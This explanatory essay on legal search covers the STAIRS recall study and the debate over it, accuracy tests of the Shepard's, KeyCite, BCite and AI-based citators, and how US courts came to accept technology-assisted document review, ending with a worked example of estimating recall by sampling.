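Nothing afterward would have corrected the lawyers' impression that they had found most of the documents. The searchers did no better in the second half of the test than in the first, as one would expect if they never learned what they had missed. Meanwhile, IBM was bringing potential customers to see this installation and having these lawyers and paralegals demonstrate it. Blair and Maron write that the results astonished the lawyers.

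### Salton's objection

Gerard Salton, a computer scientist at Cornell who had been testing automatic text searching since the 1960s, accepted the measurements but argued in *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems* (1986) that STAIRS had performed normally, even well. Any search system can be set to return a short list of mostly relevant documents or a long list with many irrelevant ones, and the lawyers had ended up with the short list.

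His main comparison was with MEDLARS, the National Library of Medicine's search service, where people assigned subject headings to every article. In a 1960s test, narrow MEDLARS searches had 80% precision and 19% recall, almost exactly the STAIRS result. Broad searches reached 89% recall, but only one in five of the articles they returned was relevant. If broad STAIRS searches had performed the same way, a lawyer could have found about 134 of 150 relevant documents by reading some 670, which would have been well worth the effort in a $237 million lawsuit.

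Blair and Maron suggested that human indexing was the better choice and, borrowing a gibe from Samuel Johnson, said it was surprising that anyone did full-text searching at all. Salton also pointed out that they had not tested a manual index. He wrote that text searching had done at least as well as manual indexing where researchers had compared them. In a NASA test on 44,000 documents, searching the words of titles and abstracts found 78% of the relevant documents, while searching by assigned subject terms found 56%. That collection was slightly larger than the BART one, so he doubted that size explained the low recall in the BART test.

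Blair and Maron published a point-by-point reply in 1990, and Blair returned to the dispute in 1996. His most useful argument is that an evaluator who barely looks for missed documents will find few of them and so report high recall. Blair's example is a study of articles from the *Harvard Business Review*, which supporters of full-text searching often cited against his own. In that study, Carol Tenopir based the total on only the relevant documents that her four kinds of search had found between them. Full-text searches did best, finding an average of 3.5 relevant documents against 1.2 for searches by subject term. If the collection held another 50 relevant documents that none of her searches found, all four methods had poor recall. In 1986 Blair had already cited Swanson's criticism that the MEDLARS test also used unreliable estimates. If Swanson was right, Salton was comparing an upper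 limit on recall for STAIRS with a probable overestimate for MEDLARS.

Salton was right about the comparison with indexing. Blair conceded in 1996 that the experiment had not tested a manual index, and could say only that he doubted one would have done much worse than 20%. He explained that the harsh verdict on full-text search had a lot to do with cost. In the late 1970s someone had to type each document into the computer, at $26 apiece, or more than $1 million for the collection. By 1996 most documents were created on a computer, and he thought the argument that full-text search was "better than nothing" had become more convincing.

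The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to about why the lawyers could not simply search more broadly. Salton thought that MEDLARS avoided floods of irrelevant results because its articles covered all of medicine, so searching for most words excluded most of the collection. The BART documents all concerned one lawsuit. Blair told Bauman that the documents had come in 13 groups, one for each issue in the complaint, and that someone had merged them without labelling which group each came from. A lawyer able to search only the accident documents could have used much looser queries. Blair agreed that 20% was not an inherent limit of full-text searching.

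None of Salton's objections changes the finding that the lawyers misjudged their own searches. If 20% recall was normal for a search that returned mostly relevant documents, then people who judged other systems by the documents they returned could have been just as wrong. Salton noted that many lawyers need high recall. The people in this test had said they needed it, and they searched until they thought they had it, but they found only about a quarter of what they wanted.

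### Are court opinions easier to search?

The test used company files, whereas lawyers used Lexis and Westlaw to find court decisions. Daniel Dabney applied the research to those services in *The Curse of Thamus* (1986). The title refers to a king in Plato who warns that writing will make people seem wise without being so. Dabney concluded only that the performance of the systems then on sale could be improved. West and Mead Data Central, which sold them, both responded, and Dabney published a reply within the year. Others joined the debate, including Jon Bing, whose contribution was called "The Curse of Boole", after the logic of "and", "or" and "not".

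Blair later described Dabney's article as the most prominent study to confirm the STAIRS findings, and wrote that it found the same poor results in case law. His description goes further than Dabney's own summary, which describes a review of existing research and its implications. Blair also reports, citing a personal communication, that West's internal studies had corroborated the results and helped persuade the company to add descriptive information to its full text. West did not publish those studies, and it had a commercial reason to like the conclusion, because Westlaw included its editors' headnotes and key numbers, which Lexis lacked.

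Critics of the STAIRS study argued that judges write more predictably than engineers, which is probably true for points of law. Judges repeat the wording of earlier decisions, and a Chicago litigator told Bauman that he found documents easily because lawyers "tend to talk with certain buzzwords", such as "open and obvious" or "willful misconduct". An opinion also has to make sense to strangers, while a company memo can refer to "your last letter". Judges don't have to avoid the word "accident" for fear of being blamed. Case law also covers every subject, so a distinctive word rules out far more of the collection than it did in the BART files.

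But lawyers who search legal decisions for the facts of a case can make the same mistake as the paralegals. The Air Force lawyers did so when they searched for "black light" and missed seven cases about "ultra violet light". Lawyers looking for precedents do have one advantage that the BART lawyers lacked, because the citations in one good decision can lead them to others.

So opinions are probably easier to search, but no one knows by how much. A lawyer in 1986 had no good reason to think that Lexis found only 20% of the relevant cases, although no published test showed that it found 75%. Later evidence suggests that a single search of case law is still far from complete. *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact* (Mart, 2017) compared six services, including Westlaw and Lexis Advance. LawNext (2017) reported that when Mart entered the same query in each, the top ten cases hardly overlapped. This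 does not measure recall, because the services may have found many of the same cases and ranked them differently. But a lawyer who reads only the first ten results from one service will miss most of the cases that the others rank in their top ten.

### What changed, and who would pay for another test

Some law firms changed how they prepared documents. Bauman describes a firm in Austin, Texas, that at first scanned everything, believing that the full text was all anyone could need. Its lawyers got more results than they could narrow down. By 1994 the firm scanned only depositions and important documents in full, indexed the rest, and grouped them by type so that a lawyer could search one group at a time. Other lawyers gave up on text searching and talked of hiring large staffs to read and code everything. Blair warned that this would not solve the problem, because a lawyer still has to tell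 the readers in advance what to look for, and people often recognize important evidence only when they see it. Howard Turtle, a researcher at West, told Bauman that studies had found neither indexing nor text searching to be better. He advised using both because each found different documents.

The software market hardly changed. Of 85 products in a 1992 industry survey that Blair cites, only five could search by concept, finding documents that used related words instead of the ones the user typed. Most of the others worked the way STAIRS had. Alternative methods did not clearly outperform plain word searching in tests, and word searching cost almost nothing once documents were on computers.

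The study had a delayed effect through Jason Baron, a government lawyer at the US National Archives. After a huge search of White House e-mail, Baron (2007) looked for research on which search methods worked best for legal evidence and found very little beyond Blair and Maron's study. His reading led to the Legal Track, a series of public tests within the government's Text Retrieval Conference. In an early result from these tests, Tomlinson (2009) found that merging a ranked search with an ordinary "and/or" search raised recall. Courts later accepted routine sampling of the documents that a search leaves out.

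Before that, few people had both the money and the motive to run such a test. Blair and Maron's test took six months, two researchers, six support staff and almost half a million dollars. The company paid because it was constantly in litigation and much depended on its evidence. But a bad result was awkward for the company, because it had other lawsuits pending and its opponents might settle less readily if they knew how much its searches missed. IBM could lose sales. Blair adds that a service that bills by the hour can earn more when its search is poor, because customers take longer to find what they want. Investors preferred improvements they could measure cheaply, such as faster delivery of documents. Users had the most to gain from a test, but no single law firm would spend half a million dollars to inform all the others.

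The government occasionally funded tests. In 1977 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, published a comparison of full-text, headnote and manual research for court staff (Sager, *An Evaluation of Computer Assisted Legal Research Systems for Federal Court Applications*). Published tests of case law search remained scarce, though. *Case law retrieval* (2022), a survey of thirty years of research, found that work on ranking court decisions lagged behind research on other kinds of search, probably in part because the companies guard their methods. By 2025 developers were connecting legal databases to language models, and Zheng, Guha and colleagues still named the lack of realistic tests as an obstacle to building such systems in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*.

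## Citators: how often the tool for checking cases is wrong

A lawyer who has found a helpful decision still has to check whether it is good law, meaning that courts would still follow it. A higher court may have reversed it on appeal, or a court may have overruled it in a later lawsuit. Later courts may also have weakened it by criticizing its reasoning or by "distinguishing" it, which means holding that it doesn't apply because the facts or the legal question are different. None of this appears in the original opinion. A citator lists the later decisions that mention a case and labels how each one treated it.

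### From printed lists to colored flags

In 1807 the Maine lawyer Simon Greenleaf based an argument on an English decision without knowing that a court had overturned it. According to the State Bar of Michigan, this led him to compile *Overruled Cases*, an alphabetical list that went through editions from 1821 to 1856. In the 1870s a publishing salesman, Frank Shepard, began selling lists of every later case that cited a given decision. LexisNexis, which now owns Shepard's, says the service had no national rival for a century. The printed volumes marked some citations with a code letter, such as "o" for overruled. A lawyer could see from the letters which later cases to worry about, but had to open another volume to read what the court had said.

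West launched KeyCite, a competitor to Shepard's, in the fall of 1997, and Shepard's left Westlaw on July 2, 1999 (Liebert, 1999, *New Shepard's vs. KeyCite*). Two months earlier, about 50 librarians who would soon have to choose between the two had gathered in Brooklyn to hear the companies argue. *The Great Citator Debate* (Szymczak, 1999) records how West's speaker, Daniel Dabney, who had written "The Curse of Thamus" before he joined the company, explained KeyCite's symbols. A red flag meant that the case was no longer good law on at least one point, and a yellow flag meant that it had some negative history but had not been reversed or overruled. Dabney insisted that editors read every case. West also had a program that moved likely negative cases to the top of the editors' lists, and the company said the program was right about half the time.

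A red flag can therefore appear on a case that is still good law on the point the lawyer needs, and a yellow flag can mean many different things. *Yellow Flag Fever* (Kirschenfeld, 2016) found 57 different explanatory phrases behind the yellow flags on 227 cases. Shepard's uses a fixed list of terms with published definitions, while KeyCite's editors mostly borrow the later court's words.

The flags appear beside the case on the screen, so a lawyer can glance at them and move on. How many lawyers do this is unknown. Kirschenfeld cites "substantial anecdotal evidence" that lawyers accept the services' assessments more or less without question, but he knew of no study based on watching lawyers use a citator.

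### Why checking became a duty

American courts decide cases by following earlier ones, so an argument built on an overruled case may have no legal support, and the other side will probably point this out. Judges in the 1990s were already calling it inexcusable not to check whether a case had been overruled. Kristina Niedringhaus wrote in Jotwell in 2019 that she and many other law teachers and judges have warned that skipping the citator can lead to anything from a scolding in court to a malpractice claim.

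Niedringhaus quotes the Shepard's advertising slogan, "Shepardize® and be sure", and KeyCite's claim to be the industry's "most complete and accurate citator". Teachers told students that they must use a citator, and the companies told them that they could trust it. The teachers' advice is good even if the companies' claim is false, because a flawed citator still catches some cases that are no longer good law. But lawyers who had met their duty to check a case by looking at the citator's flag had little reason to wonder how often the flag was wrong.

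### Hellyer's 357 citing relationships

In *Evaluating Shepard's, KeyCite, and BCite for Case Validation Accuracy* (2018), Paul Hellyer, a librarian at William & Mary Law School, tested how often Shepard's, KeyCite and Bloomberg Law's BCite were wrong. He collected 357 citing relationships, each a later decision citing an earlier one, that at least one of the three services had labeled as negative. He then read the opinions and judged whether each service had described the relationships correctly.

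His standard was fairly generous. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026), which reused his annotations, explains that he accepted every label a reasonable expert might choose. If a court had arguably both criticized and questioned a case, either label counted as correct. He marked relationships as ambiguous where experts might disagree about the treatment, and excluding those leaves 329 relationships.

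Of the 357 negative relationships, Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabeled about a third, and BCite missed or mislabeled more than two thirds. All three services agreed that there was negative treatment in only 53, or 15%. Hellyer concluded that the answer a lawyer gets about a weakened case depends mainly on which service the lawyer uses.

False alarms explain little of this disagreement. Demir and Canbaz could obtain the later opinion for 239 of the relationships, and Hellyer had judged only ten of those neutral. Differences in the services' policies probably explain more. In 132 of the 239, the court had merely distinguished the earlier case, and the services have never agreed on when to use the label "distinguished". As of 1999, for instance, Shepard's had traditionally used it only when the citing case was in the same regional series of reports as the earlier case, while KeyCite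 used it for citing cases from anywhere in the country.

Policy doesn't explain the worst errors. The US Supreme Court had later overruled four of the cases in the sample. Each service mislabeled at least one of the relationships involved, and one service gave three of the four cases a label other than "overruled". Hellyer found that such mistakes also led to wrong labels for other citing cases. Suppose the Supreme Court overrules a decision and an editor records it as "distinguished". A year later, an appeals court remarks that it can no longer apply the decision. That remark should be labeled "overruling recognized", but an editor who consults the existing record will find no overruling and may choose a milder label again. A lawyer who then checks the decision sees two mild labels that seem to confirm each other.

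The three services mostly found the later cases. According to Niedringhaus, the cases they missed were unpublished ones, which matter less to lawyers, and the bigger problem in all three was that editors misread what a later court had done. A lawyer who ignored the flags and read the listed cases would have avoided most of the errors. The errors would have harmed lawyers who used the flags to decide which cases to skip.

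Kirschenfeld's smaller study shows how an editor can misread a case. In *Brandenburger v. Thompson*, a federal appeals court had allowed a certain kind of legal fee award. A later court listed *Brandenburger* among several such decisions, then noted that the Supreme Court had since disapproved the practice. KeyCite labelled *Brandenburger* "disagreed with", although the later court had expressed no disagreement of its own. Shepard's labelled it "questioned", which it defines to include cases that a higher court has undermined. For *Reed v. Reed*, Shepard's correctly showed a partial overruling with its red symbol, while KeyCite showed no flag.

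Kirschenfeld judged Shepard's right in 11 of 17 cases and KeyCite right in nine. He picked those 17 because the two services used different words for the same later decision, so the scores don't measure how the services perform when they agree.

### What the sample leaves out

Hellyer could examine only relationships that at least one of the three services had flagged, so an overruling that all three missed never entered his sample. Tenopir's study of the *Harvard Business Review*, which Blair criticized in the STAIRS dispute, had the same weakness. If a citator mishandled 100 of 300 known negative relationships, and all three services missed another 100, its measured failure rate would be a third but its real rate would be half.

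Shepard's and KeyCite can make the same error. Both gave *Mulhall v. Advance Security* a yellow symbol because of the same later case, and both missed a 2003 decision that had overruled *Mulhall* on one point. Bad Law Bot, a simple program from the research company Fastcase, found that decision by searching opinions for stock phrases such as "overruled on other grounds".

People have also read too much into Hellyer's result. *Future Citators*, a page by Midpage, a start-up building its own citator, asks whether the leading services are "Right 66% Of The Time?" Most citations are not negative, and Hellyer's sample excludes almost all of those. Suppose 100 later decisions cite a case and three of them treat it negatively. A service that misses one of the three has failed on a third of the negative treatment but handled 99 of the 100 citations correctly. It may even show the right flag, because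 the flag reflects the most serious treatment the service has found. The one-third failure rate that Hellyer measured is serious because it applies to the citations a lawyer most needs to know about, but it is not the failure rate for all citations.

### Thirty cases from New Jersey

A test by a New Jersey law librarian seems to contradict him. For *Three citators*, published by the state's association of law librarians (NJLLA), the librarian searched New Jersey decisions for "we disapprove" and compiled 30 cases that a later court had disapproved at least in part. Shepard's flagged 29 of them. KeyCite gave 27 of them red flags for the disapproval and two others yellow flags. In the last case, it recorded the overruling decision as only a citation, but still red-flagged the case because a third court had noticed the overruling.

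The results differ mainly because the tests counted different things. The New Jersey tester found cases by the words "we disapprove", which a computer can also find. Over half of the relationships in the part of Hellyer's sample that Demir and Canbaz used were cases of distinguishing, which is milder and a matter of interpretation. The New Jersey count also gave credit for any warning, even where Shepard's had labeled a disapproval "criticized", while Hellyer asked whether the label was acceptable. The two results are compatible if Shepard's and KeyCite are good at catching blunt rejections and much worse at catching subtler treatment. Hellyer's four Supreme Court cases suggest that the tools may not catch even blunt rejections reliably, though 30 cases from one state and four from another sample can't settle the matter.

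BCite did badly on both tests. It showed a red symbol for only six of the 30 New Jersey cases and listed 18 of the disapprovals as positive treatment. When the tester checked again in August 2011, Bloomberg had changed five of those 18 to negative, but one case that had carried a caution was now listed as positive.

### What changed after the findings

Teaching changed less than one might expect, partly because teachers were already giving the right advice. Textbooks had long told students that there is no substitute for reading the later case, and a comparison by William Taylor in 2000 had led to the advice to check both main services. A handout from the University of San Diego tells students that flags "don't do the analysis for you". Kirschenfeld wanted teachers to go further and stop presenting the citator as a final formality. He argued that a flag that only means "read this case" adds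 little, since a competent lawyer has to read it anyway. That is too harsh, because a case may have hundreds of later citations, and a flag can at least suggest where a busy lawyer might begin.

No professional rule seems to have changed in response to Hellyer's article. The general duty of competence already covered the problem, and it doesn't specify how accurate a citator must be. Hellyer sent his results to the three companies before publication and answered some of their criticisms in the article. The clearest effect has been in marketing, where new companies cite him to argue that the old services are unreliable.

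LexisNexis makes the same argument about its rival with different evidence. *Shepard's Signal™ vs. Westlaw® KeyCite®* (LexisNexis, 2026) compares the symbols on 1,000 cases and reports that Shepard's marked 98.7% of them and KeyCite 22.7%. Most of the Shepard's symbols were green or blue, for positive treatment or useful discussion, and KeyCite has no such flags. For warnings alone, the figures are 26.6% and 22.7%, and for red symbols they are 2.6% and 2.4%. Nobody read the opinions to check which warnings were right, and the similar totals don't show that the two services put red symbols on the same cases. LexisNexis nevertheless calls Shepard's "3x more accurate" on a sales page about an earlier count of the same kind, although a service can add symbols without becoming more accurate.

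### Automated citators

For most of this history, a company needed a large staff of editors and its own collection of court opinions to build a competing citator. Free collections and language models have removed much of that barrier. LawSites (2024) reported new citators from vLex and Paxton in the same month, and TechBuzz News (2026) reported another from Filevine in July 2026. Paxton published its own accuracy scores, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Paxton AI Launches ‘Citator’, Publishes Accuracy Scores* (2024). Independent tests so far have covered the underlying models more than the finished products.

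Demir and Canbaz gave four models text from the later opinions in Hellyer's sample and asked them to classify how each one treated the earlier case. With five broad categories, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 79.1% of the time. But a program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have scored 65%, because that answer was acceptable for 156 of the 239 relationships. Gemini recognized 70% of the cases in the most serious category, which covers overruling and reversal. With 16 narrow labels, the best model was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, at 67.7%.

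These scores can't be compared with the one-third failure rate of Shepard's and KeyCite. The models were given the relevant later case and chose mainly among negative labels, while a working citator has to find the few negative citations among all the others. The models also made some of the same mistakes as commercial citators. When a later court corrected a party's overbroad reading of *Kail v. Heckler*, Gemini treated the correction as a limit on *Kail* itself, and at least one commercial service had also marked that citation as negative.

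Overruling should be easier, since courts usually announce it. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) gave five models the full text of Supreme Court opinions and asked which earlier cases each had overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro named them all correctly for 73% of 236 entries and GPT-5 for 71%. GPT-5 was right on 82% of opinions since 1954, but on only six of the 17 from before 1882. A model that named only one of two overruled cases got no credit. But even when asked only whether one named case had overruled another, GPT-5 wrongly answered "false" 55 times, even though it had been given the opinion. Developers have since released stronger models, so the best systems of late 2026 would probably score higher.

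Free Law Project (2025), a nonprofit that publishes court opinions, has been testing models for an open citator, which could matter a great deal to people who can't afford the commercial ones, according to WisBlawg's *Is It Still Good Law?* (2025). In early results, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet had recall above 90% and an F1 score, an average of precision and recall weighted toward the lower of the two, above 80%. A system exactly at both thresholds would have a precision of 72%, so 28 of every 100 warnings would be false. Accepting that many false warnings in return for high recall may be sensible, because a lawyer can dismiss a false warning by reading one case. In September 2025, Free Law Project was still recruiting legal professionals to help finish the work.

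Even a perfect citator would not show that a case supports the sentence it is cited for. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested whether AI models could check this by altering real citations. Fourteen model configurations caught at least 93% of the citations that pointed to an unrelated case. When only the page number within the right case was changed, they caught between 37% and 61% of the errors in court opinions, often accepting a page because it was on the same general topic. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged the fewest valid citations (4%) but also caught the fewest wrong page numbers.

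The makers of the new tools sometimes describe the tools' limits plainly. Paxton warns on its help page that a missing badge means only that its citator did not flag the case, not that anyone has confirmed it as good law. The same is true of unflagged cases on KeyCite, which made up more than three-quarters of the cases in the LexisNexis count.

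## How courts came to accept machine review of documents

A lawyer who doubts a citator's flag can read the later case, but lawyers can't check the software that searches evidence for a large lawsuit the same way, because it may set aside millions of documents. During discovery, a stage of American civil cases, each side can demand documents that bear on the dispute, and the other side must find them and hand them over. Discovery became very expensive once companies did most of their business by e-mail. Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras of the RAND Institute for Civil Justice reported in 2012 that reviewing documents made up 73% of the cost of producing electronic evidence.

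In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), the federal magistrate judge Andrew Peck described an employer that had about three million e-mails to search and expected to pay $5 for each document its lawyers reviewed. Reading them all would have cost about $15 million. Keywords did not narrow the search much. "Training" alone matched 165,208 documents, and one plaintiff's name matched 201,179.

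The side that searches also has a reason to do it badly, because its files may contain an e-mail that would lose it the case. Its opponent can't look through those files to see what it left out. So a lawyer who wanted to use software might have to persuade an opponent and a judge that it would find the damaging documents too.

### Software that learns from lawyers' decisions

In technology-assisted review, also called predictive coding, lawyers first read some of the documents and mark each one relevant or irrelevant. The software compares the words in the two groups and scores every unread document for likely relevance. In a suit over destroyed evidence, "shred" would probably raise a document's score and "lunch" would lower it. The lawyers then mark another batch, the software updates its scores, and the cycle repeats until a test suggests that more reading would turn up few more relevant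 documents. Peck points out that anyone with a spam filter already uses this technique.

*Does the LLMperor Have New Clothes?*, a 2024 National Law Review article by the lawyers Maura Grossman and Jason Baron and the computer scientist Gordon Cormack, distinguishes two versions of machine review. In the older one, the lawyers stop training the software at some point, and it then sorts or ranks all the documents they have not read. In the newer one, the software keeps showing the lawyers the unread documents most likely to be relevant and learns from each decision, until they have seen nearly all the relevant ones.

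In both versions, lawyers don't have to guess which words other people used, as the STAIRS searchers tried and failed to do. They only have to recognize a relevant document when they read it. But software trained on e-mails about "the accident" may give a low score to one about "the unfortunate incident", so a run of irrelevant batches doesn't prove that no relevant e-mails remain.

### How well people did when they read everything

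Many lawyers believed that software had to match the standard set by people reading every document. In 2010 Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot tested that standard on documents that lawyers had reviewed for the Justice Department during the merger of Verizon and MCI. Two new teams of professional reviewers read the same 5,000 documents. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, calculated from the results that the two teams agreed on only 28% of the documents that either had marked relevant. Each new team's overlap with the original review was about 16%.

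Roitblat's group also had two companies sort the documents with software. The software found 46% and 53% of the documents that the original review had marked relevant, and the new teams of readers found 49% and 53%. The software had somewhat better precision. But people had produced the original review too, so nobody could say which disagreements were mistakes. When a senior lawyer settled the disagreements between the two new teams, their recall measured against his rulings was 77% and 84%. Changing the standard used for comparison affected the scores far more than using software instead of people did.

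Grossman and Cormack found a better answer key in the Legal Track, the public tests that Baron had helped to start. In 2009 the organizers gave teams 836,165 e-mails and attachments from Enron, the bankrupt energy company, and seven invented requests for documents. A senior lawyer decided what counted as relevant to each request. After the teams submitted their results, reviewers judged the relevance of a sample of about 7,000 documents for each request. Law students did most of this work for some requests, and lawyers from document-review companies did the rest. Teams could appeal to the senior lawyer, whose ruling was final.

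The organizers had set up this reading to score the teams. Grossman and Cormack used it as a stand-in for manual review and estimated how well the readers would have done on the whole collection. They compared the readers with two of the eleven teams. H5, a San Francisco company, wrote large numbers of very narrow queries. The University of Waterloo, whose entry Cormack worked on, adapted a spam filter.

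| Subject of the request | Technology-assisted: recall | Precision | Manual: recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 77.8% | 91.2% | 75.6% | 5.0% |
| Deals under an accounting standard | 67.3% | 88.4% | 79.9% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5% | 69.2% | 25.2% | 12.5% |
| Destruction of documents | 76.2% | 84.4% | 36.9% | 25.5% |
| Football and gambling | 76.1% | 90.7% | 79.0% | 89.0% |
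| Average | 76.7% | 84.7% | 59.3% | 31.7% |

The difference in average precision was far too large to be due to chance. The difference in average recall was not statistically significant, and the readers had somewhat higher recall on two requests. The study's strongest practical result was the reduction in human effort. People on the two teams read only 1.9% of the collection on average. Waterloo spent about 30 hours on each request, while a person reading the whole collection at Waterloo's fastest pace, 20 documents a minute, would have needed almost 700 hours.

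One professional reviewer looking for documents about football and gambling rejected an e-mail telling a colleague that he owed $80 for fantasy football. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that reviewers had missed on two requests. They judged 65% of these to be plain errors, 31% to be misreadings of the senior lawyer's definition and only 4% to be debatable. They argued again in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review* that most inconsistency between reviewers is human error. e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012) describes other researchers who think that relevance itself is fuzzy. Careful reviewers can reduce errors, but if relevance is fuzzy, no recall figure can be exact, including those for software.

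### What the 2011 study left open

Grossman and Cormack chose the two teams that seemed most likely to beat manual review, and knew before starting that these teams had the best scores on the five requests. To correct for this, they multiplied their p-values by eleven, the number of teams, and the precision result remained statistically significant. The 24 entries in the 2009 test averaged 41% recall and 51% precision. A typical entry found a smaller share of the relevant documents than the human readers in the study did, although that average includes two requests beyond the five in the study.

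The appeals may also have favored the teams. The teams could argue their side while nobody argued for the readers, and they won about 90% of their appeals on average. But the readers benefited from any mistake that the teams did not appeal, and they had more detailed instructions than the teams. The readers' precision figures also depended heavily on a few documents. The organizers had sampled lightly from the documents that no team had selected, so each sampled document counted for many others. When the information scientist William Webber recalculated the figures for one request without that weighting, the law students' precision rose from 5% to 41%.

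People also read every document that Waterloo produced, so some of the precision credited to technology came from them. In *Humans Against the Machines* (2020), Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues argued that this human review was indispensable. They took a real legal matter with more than 10 million documents, set the software to find 75% of the relevant ones, and had people review what it selected. They reported that the human review raised precision from 81% to 96% and lowered recall by less than three percentage points.

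In *Reaffirming the Superiority of Human Attorneys in Legal Document Review*, Grossman and Cormack (2021) recalculated the figures. If 80.69% of the 1,602 sampled documents that the software had selected were relevant, the sample contained 1,293 relevant documents. The reviewers kept 1,384 documents, 1,236 of them relevant, so precision rose only to 89%. They also discarded 57 relevant documents, which reduced recall from 75% to about 72%. Keeling and colleagues denied making an error. On either account, the reviewers removed irrelevant documents but also lost some relevant ones.

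The evidence therefore supported only the claim that some combinations of people and software had matched or beaten a full manual review, with people reading a small fraction of the documents. A lawyer who bought a different product, or used the same one carelessly, could not assume the same result.

### *Da Silva Moore*: agreement on the method, a fight over the details

Few lawyers wanted to be the first to defend machine review in court. In October 2011, Judge Peck wrote in a trade magazine that many lawyers and their clients seemed to be waiting for a judge to approve the software. He knew of no decision on it, and told them to treat his article as a sign of approval until one appeared. He soon had the chance to write that decision himself, in a lawsuit by five women who alleged that the advertising company Publicis and its public relations subsidiary, MSL, paid and promoted women less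 than men. When MSL's lawyers mentioned the software at a court conference, Peck joked that they must have thought they had gone to heaven when he was assigned their case.

The plaintiffs objected to how MSL planned to use the method, not to the method itself, and their own consultant told the court that his company was a big proponent of it. They especially objected to MSL's proposal to review and hand over only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, at an estimated cost of $200,000. Peck refused to approve that limit in advance, calling it a "pig in a poke". Stopping at 40,000 would be wrong if the next 40,000 were also full of important evidence, and nobody could know whether they were until the software had ranked the documents.

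Under the procedure that Peck accepted, MSL's senior lawyers first coded a random sample of 2,399 e-mails. They added examples from keyword searches, including some 4,000 documents found with the plaintiffs' own keywords. They would then train the software in seven rounds, checking at least 500 documents in each. Afterwards they would read another random sample of 2,399 from the documents the software had rejected, to see whether it had missed anything important. MSL would show the plaintiffs every document it had coded, relevant or not, except those protected by legal privilege. If the software still gave strange results after seven rounds, Peck could order more. People would also read each document the software predicted to be relevant before MSL handed it over.

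The plaintiffs then objected to the whole arrangement, saying that MSL's lawyers could not certify the result as complete. Peck replied that no lawyer could honestly certify that for three million e-mails, whatever the method, and that the rules required only a reasonable search. The plaintiffs also invoked the standard that judges use to screen expert testimony. Peck answered that this standard governs evidence at trial, where the court would judge each e-mail on its own merits, however MSL had found it.

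Their third and best objection was that the procedure didn't say how many relevant documents could turn up in the rejected sample before MSL failed the test. Peck thought it was too early to decide. He wrote that one "smoking gun" might require retraining the software, while several documents that repeated known facts might not matter. This was sensible, but it meant that the parties would run the test without having agreed on what result would pass.

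In his opinion of February 24, 2012, Peck called the superiority of manual review a myth, citing Roitblat's group and Grossman and Cormack. This claim was stronger than Roitblat's inconclusive comparison could support, and Grossman and Cormack's 2011 study had found no significant overall difference in recall. But Peck didn't need software to be better than perfect reading, because MSL couldn't afford to read three million e-mails and keyword searches had a poor record, including 20% recall in the STAIRS test. He also stressed that the parties had agreed to use the software and that he had not ordered it. The district judge, Andrew Carter, upheld his rulings on April 26.

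### Permission without compulsion

Other judges soon cited the same evidence. Grossman and Cormack's list of *Selected Court Citations* includes an opinion from the same year by Judge Shira Scheindlin in a suit against the US immigration enforcement agency. By 2015, Peck wrote in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, it was settled law that courts would let a party use technology-assisted review on its own documents if it wanted to. Courts in Ireland, the United Kingdom and Australia have also approved the method, according to Grossman and Cormack.

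Lawyers were slower than judges to accept predictive coding. Four years after *Da Silva Moore*, Grossman and Cormack still called adoption "remarkably slow", as quoted in National Law Review's *Explanation of the Legal Profession’s Remarkably Slow Adoption of Predictive Coding*. A favorable ruling had removed one reason to hesitate, but a lawyer still had to learn the procedure, pay for it and perhaps show an opponent documents that would have stayed private in a keyword search.

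Peck had left open whether a court could force a party to use the method. The plaintiffs in *Kleen Products v. Packaging Corporation of America*, a Chicago case, were then asking for such an order, but they dropped the demand before the judge ruled on it. Peck answered the question in *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), in which a former city employee wanted the city to use technology-assisted review and the city preferred keywords. Peck thought her method was better but refused to impose it, because the side that holds the documents is normally best placed to choose how to search them. He added that it might one day be unreasonable to refuse to use the software, but it was not yet.

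American courts left the choice of method mainly to the party doing the search, which makes it more important to check the result. In 2018 the court in a price-fixing case, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, adopted a validation procedure that applied to manual review as well as to software. Grossman and Cormack wrote in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools* that, as of January 2021, no outside organization had begun certifying the products. In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), they compared parts of the market to sellers of patent medicine, who relied on testimonials instead of tests.

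### Working out what the software missed

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 documents. The software selects 100,000, and lawyers read them and find that 80,000 are relevant, so precision is 80%. The lawyers then read a random sample of 2,000 from the 900,000 documents left out and find that 20, or 1%, are relevant.

Estimated relevant documents missed = 900,000 × 1% = 9,000

Estimated recall = 80,000 ÷ (80,000 + 9,000) = about 90%

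Another random sample might have contained 15 relevant documents or 26. At the usual 95% confidence level, finding 20 in 2,000 is consistent with a true rate of about 0.6% to 1.5%. The software may therefore have missed between 5,500 and 13,900 relevant documents, which puts recall between roughly 94% and 85%. Halving the width of that range would require a sample about four times as large, which would cost more. But at $5 a document, the sample of 2,000 costs $10,000, while reading everything left out would cost $4.5 million.

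The 1% figure is the share of rejected documents that were relevant. It is easy to mistake for the share of relevant documents that the software missed, which was about 10%. If the software had found only 3,000 relevant documents and missed the same 9,000, the sample would have looked identical, but recall would have been 25%. An opponent who hears only that "99% of the rejected documents were irrelevant" therefore can't tell what share of the relevant documents the software found.

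The range of 85% to 94% also assumes that the people reading the sample made no mistakes. Suppose the sample contained 30 relevant documents and they overlooked ten. The software would have missed about 13,500 relevant documents, and recall would be about 86%, not 90%. A larger sample would not correct this error. People who know the software has rejected every document in front of them may also expect to find nothing. The *Broiler Chicken* procedure guarded against that by mixing selected and rejected documents in the sample and hiding the earlier decisions from the reviewers.

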